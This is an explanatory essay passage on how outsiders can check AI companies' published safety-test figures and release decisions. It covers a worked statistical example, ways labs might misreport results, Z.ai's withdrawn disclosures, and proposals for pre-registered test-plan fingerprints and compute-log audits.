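Outsiders can learn a great deal about a model from its weights, but almost nothing about how the company decided to release it. Suppose a model card reports four harmful answers in 1,000, and an outside group using the same settings runs 5,000 new prompts of the same kind and gets 60 harmful answers, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce four or fewer harmful answers less than 1 percent of the time, so chance variation in the test described probably does not explain the published figure.

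The outsiders still can't tell what happened without the company's internal records. The company may have run the test several times and reported the best result, though the chance of getting four or fewer at least once in ten runs would be only about 7 percent. It may also have trained the model on the prompts, used a lenient grader or tested another checkpoint. If the company kept its prompts private, it could also reply that the outside group's prompts were harder.

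Waivers are even harder to detect. Because Z.ai published no framework for GLM-5.2, outsiders don't know whether the model had to meet any condition, let alone whether someone waived one. They also can't tell from the weights whether a safety engineer objected, whether the company trained a more dangerous version and kept it private, or whether it stopped a test early because the scores looked bad.

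Employees sometimes reveal such things, but Colville notes that many Chinese labs have no policy to protect whistleblowers. Labs can also withdraw information they disclosed voluntarily. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down. It now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

To make its account more credible to outsiders, a company can publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan and thresholds before testing. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but they would no longer match it if anyone changed a word. OpenAI could have done this with the thresholds it wouldn't show its reviewers. After the release, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could compare the plan with the fingerprint, and the model card with the log of test runs.

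The log could be incomplete, so the auditor should also ask for the records of computing use. If those records show that the company ran the safety suite 40 times and the log lists only 25 runs, the company needs to explain the other 15.
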